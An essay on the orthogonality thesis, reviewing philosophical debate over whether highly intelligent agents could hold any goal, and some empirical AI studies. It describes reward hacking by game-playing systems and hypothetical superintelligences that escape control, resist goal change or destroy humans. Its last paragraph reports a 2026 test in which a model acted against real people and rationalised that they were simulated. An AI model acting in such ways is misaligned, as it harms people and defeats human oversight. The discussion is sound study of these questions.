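The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because it was becoming unprofitable. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the sugar colonies were still flourishing when Parliament banned the slave trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for 60 years. If this is roughly right, economic interest can't explain why Britain acted.

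Self-interest helps to explain how the British campaigners against slavery won. In 1806 the abolitionist lawyer James Stephen helped devise a law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to enemy colonies. Its supporters presented it as a way to win the war and said little about humanity. It passed easily and ended well over half of the British slave trade, so there was much less left to defend when Parliament voted to abolish the trade in 1807. When Parliament voted to end slavery itself in 1833, it bought off the slave owners with £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners without pay until 1838.

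## Could a highly intelligent agent have any goal at all?

Abolitionists and slave traders had all grown up depending on other people, and natural selection had shaped their brains for living in groups. So where moral argument changed what they did, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from intelligence and how much from feelings that nearly everyone shares. To separate the two, philosophers imagine an intelligent agent with no evolutionary history, usually an artificial one.

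Comparing humans with each other can't settle whether a highly intelligent agent could have any goal at all. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, repeats an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Their intellect may have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of those who left Germany had lost their posts because they were Jewish, and two Nobel-winning physicists, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. Even if the pattern is real, all of these scientists had human minds, so it may not hold for other kinds of intelligent agent.

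### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asks readers to picture a space of all possible minds. Human minds form a tight cluster in it. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, so they are close neighbours in this space. Intelligent aliens might be far from this cluster, though evolution would probably have made them care about such things as food, injury or their young. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible.

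Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", his term for a final end. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point.

By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging to have painful dental work on Tuesdays. The words "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

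Anyone who agrees with Hume that beliefs can't motivate without a desire will find the thesis easy to accept, but Bostrom says it could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have moral beliefs that motivate it, but also some other desire strong enough to override them. Or it might be extremely intelligent and never form such beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. The first possibility partly concedes the opposing view, because an agent that felt some pull towards sparing people would have one good motive, even if a stronger desire led it to kill them.

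### What the thesis leaves open

Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it allows a strong correlation between intelligence and good goals, which people often miss. Similarly, almost any first name could go with almost any surname, yet far more people are called Giovanni Rossi than Giovanni Murphy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that very few combinations are impossible from the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motives. It argues that Stuart Armstrong's well-known defence of the thesis reads more naturally as the second claim.

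Armstrong's argument, which *Arguing orthogonality published form* summarises, has three steps:

1. Superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist in our universe.
2. If people can build artificial agents as intelligent as humans, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals.
3. The same is true of any superintelligent agent that people could build, directly or indirectly.

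Armstrong has also asked how good a chess computer would have to become at chess before it started feeding the hungry. No amount of skill at chess would make it do so. But a chess computer has no concept of hunger, and it is harder to say whether an agent that understood hunger as well as we do would feed the hungry.

The thesis also allows for such an agent. Dung points out that a superintelligence might give the best answers about what one ought to do, and write the best papers on ethics, while caring only about paperclips. Barry Minkow's lectures on fraud are a modest human example of the same combination.

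### Whether an intelligent agent would question its goals

Many people who fear that AI could destroy humanity combine the orthogonality thesis with a prediction that AI will become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that "intelligence" means different things in the two claims. In the prediction it means *general intelligence*, which includes every mental ability people have, while in the thesis it means *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a generally intelligent agent could too.

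Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent AI that wants to win at the board game Go. People who believe such an AI would be dangerous readily imagine it planning to rob a bank so that it can bribe its opponent, or to kill all humans to improve its chances, but they never seem to imagine it thinking that killing everyone would be bad. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to assume the AI could think the first kind of thought but not the second.

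Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through the four explanations that they suggest for why such an AI might keep a terrible goal:

- It can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rules this out, because people can, and a superintelligence can do whatever people can.
- It could reflect on them but doesn't. He thinks it sometimes would, though how often may depend on its design.
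- It reflects but never changes them. He thinks this is nearly right.
- It changes them but doesn't act on the new ones. He rules this out, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve.

He defends the third explanation by asking how the agent would compare two goals. The only standard it has is its present goal. Suppose it expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps that goal, and a thousand if it switches to preserving ecosystems. Judged by the number of paperclips, it should keep its goal. Dung compares the agent to a football player who wants his team to win. Wanting something else would work against that aim, since he might join the other side. So the agent may be able to change its goal for moral reasons but have no motive to do so.

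This is a good reply to Müller and Cannon if an agent can assess its goals only by the goals it already has. Bernard Williams assumed much the same about people, and his opponents will reject the assumption here too. Thomas Nagel, for example, would say that someone's agony gives any agent a reason to stop causing it, whatever the agent wants.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making AI couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its original goal must have been to make paperclips only until something worthier came along. But then no agent could count as a counterexample, because we could redescribe the original goal of any agent that changed its goal. Häggström later admits that his answer is somewhat circular.

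Humans seem to change their final ends. Dung suggests that our real final ends may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, or that humans may differ from artificial agents in this respect. Häggström thinks that people try out different aims because they don't know clearly what they want, whereas a paperclip maximiser would know exactly. That fits a banker who retrains as a teacher and realises that he had always wanted to teach, but it fits less well with a woman who had never thought about pigs and comes to care about them after reading about factory farms. Basic drives don't explain her change either, and people on hunger strike act against even the drive for food.

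### When changing a goal pays

Even a paperclip maximiser would sometimes have reason to change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI capturing it and ordering it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, its captor will make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser replaces its original goal with the new one.

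In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that the need to make believable promises could have the same effect. Suppose an AI would gain 10 paperclips if a woman called Alice helped it, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its gain by 3. Once she has helped, the AI would gain nothing by rewarding her. Alice can see this, so she doesn't help and the AI gets no paperclips. If the AI can change itself so that it really cares about keeping its word, and Alice can see that it has, she will help and the AI will end up with 7.

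This resembles the case of the prisoner who gains by coming to care about keeping agreements, and it has the same limits. The AI must need other agents, and they must be able to see at least part of what it values. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change its values. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong thesis, that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, that each combination is possible in some environment. They think their examples refute only the strong one.

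The pressure to be believable also doesn't always favour good goals. An AI that wants to make its threats credible might give itself a desire for revenge. What it comes to value depends on how other agents respond to it, and they may reward kindness or ruthlessness.

### The argument from moral realism

Häggström also considers what would have to be true for intelligence to guarantee good goals:

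1. Moral realism is true.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn the moral truths.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

If all three hold, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would learn that killing people is wrong and stop. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

Two of the ideas behind it are fairly popular with specialists. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that included experts in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Among these experts, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If the answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would favour both realism and internalism (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely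 than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

Even those who favour both views needn't accept Häggström's third premise, which is much stronger than ordinary internalism. Most internalists accept that other desires can outweigh a moral motive, so an AI might be slightly reluctant to kill people but have a much stronger desire to make paperclips. Many also say that moral judgements motivate only agents who meet certain conditions, such as being psychologically normal, and a superintelligence might not meet them.

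Dung's main reply is to grant that moral judgements always motivate, but to argue that this restricts only what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists wouldn't have to call this impossible. They could say, as they do of human amoralists, that it used moral words without making a real moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting."

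The reply shows that internalism alone won't protect anyone, but it doesn't fully refute the argument. The second premise says that a superintelligence would *know* that killing is wrong, and knowing this requires sincerely believing it. If Dung's paperclip maker is possible, then on an internalist view it must lack some moral knowledge, however intelligent it is. So the dispute is over whether intelligence is enough to acquire that knowledge. Bostrom suggests that an agent could plan flawlessly and still lack some further faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. That seems plausible, since it is hard to see how better prediction and planning would supply a faculty that has to include a motive.

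*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of coming to share values. But the argument also requires the AI to be a genuine moral agent, and the orthogonality thesis leaves open whether a superintelligence would be one. *Against Coercion* adds that an AI that is a genuine moral agent would follow objective values even if its designers wanted something else.

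People might not welcome a superintelligence that acted on the true morality. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom in which that morality requires everyone to maximise pleasure. The superintelligence would then have strong reason to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are inefficient at this, so it would convert us too. Someone who saw it destroy the Earth might therefore be unable to tell whether it had found the moral truth. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe goes to pleasure.

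Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an agent's goals might change as it reflects and then become stable. Agents could end up with almost any goals if the orthogonality thesis is true, or all with the right ones if Häggström's three premises are true. Between these extremes, there could be several stable sets of goals, some much better than others, and which one an agent reached would depend on the goals it started with.

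### Whether learning facts requires learning values

Peter Railton offers a different reason to expect intelligence and morality to go together. In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that the abilities to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features may have a common root. A toddler who finds out that stoves burn and that hitting makes her brother cry may be learning both in much the same way. If so, it might be difficult to remove a system's moral responsiveness without damaging its general intelligence.

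Railton can accept the orthogonality thesis, because he doesn't claim that a superintelligence would have to be moral. But if he is right, an amoral superintelligence would be unlikely, which would matter more in practice than whether one is possible. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. This is weak support, because the correlation between psychopathy and low intelligence is very small.

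Dung gives the same answer to Railton as to Müller and Cannon, that moral ability isn't moral motivation. This is a good answer if responding to someone's distress just means noticing it, which swindlers do very well. But if responding includes being moved to help, the answer fails, because Railton's suggestion is also about motives. Railton would then need evidence that people can't learn facts well without acquiring good motives, which is hard to believe given how well swindlers learn them.

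In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that intelligence and values evolved together in living things. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less food or more poison. An animal protects itself from poisoning by spitting out berries that taste bitter. Eyesight picks out dangers and opportunities rather than recording everything equally. In each case, what the organism can detect depends on what it needs.

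Heylighen also thinks that any intelligence needs values to select which possibilities it considers. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Nobody could examine them all, and real life offers far more possibilities than chess, so an agent has to ignore nearly all of them.

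*Large language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting how human writing continues. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. If someone asked one to design the most productive paperclip factory, it would never propose using people as raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible suggestion.

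Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs some way to pick out what matters, but the values it uses needn't be moral. A fox is good at noticing rabbits because it eats them. Chess programs cope with the huge number of possible move sequences by learning which positions tend to lead to a win, and don't need to value anything else. His point about language models may explain why they usually give decent answers, but it concerns one way of building an AI, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and arguments for it.

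### Evidence from AI systems

Dung finds some support for the thesis in *reinforcement learning*, in which engineers give a system a numerical reward for what it does and adjust it to earn more. They can do this with almost any reward. Some systems trained to play video games have found ways to collect points without playing properly, such as endlessly going round in circles. As these systems become more skilful, they just get better at collecting points.

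That suggests that skill and goals can vary independently, at least in simple settings. A game is much narrower than the world, and Dung leaves open whether engineers could teach a system to handle a wide range of real problems using any reward they chose. It is also unclear whether a system that earns points has a goal in the sense a person does.

More capable AI models now tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, argue that this comes mainly from training that developers add for this purpose, such as rewarding answers that people approve of, rather than from intelligence itself. A highly capable model without that training doesn't behave as well. Newer cars also tend to be both faster and safer than old ones, but the speed isn't what makes them safer. Capability may still help, since a system that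 understands what people mean by fairness should be easier to train to treat them fairly.

Myers and Everett also studied what people expect of intelligent machines, in nine experiments with 3,895 participants, mostly British. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, then learned that a breakthrough had made him or it vastly more intelligent. The researchers told them that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. Participants rated Tom or OmegaAI from 1 to 7 on moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and on moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm.

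After the breakthrough, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. So people thought that becoming better at achieving goals would make an agent care more about others, especially if that agent was a machine. In another experiment, the researchers asked directly what effect the extra intelligence would have. People expected it to make an agent more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

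These results show that many people fail to separate knowing what is right from caring about it, even after reading a definition of intelligence that mentions neither. The results are about what people believe, so they don't show whether the orthogonality thesis is true. Myers and Everett worry that people who trust AI because it is clever may see less need for the training that makes it behave well.

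*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a July 2026 security test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people unconnected with the test, though no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations that recreated the situation. The model often did the same in these, even where it answered, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. That looks like a gap between judgement and conduct, but in its reasoning the model also often concluded, on poor grounds, that the people were simulated. It is therefore unclear whether the model was more like an amoralist or like the students who cheat and find an excuse.
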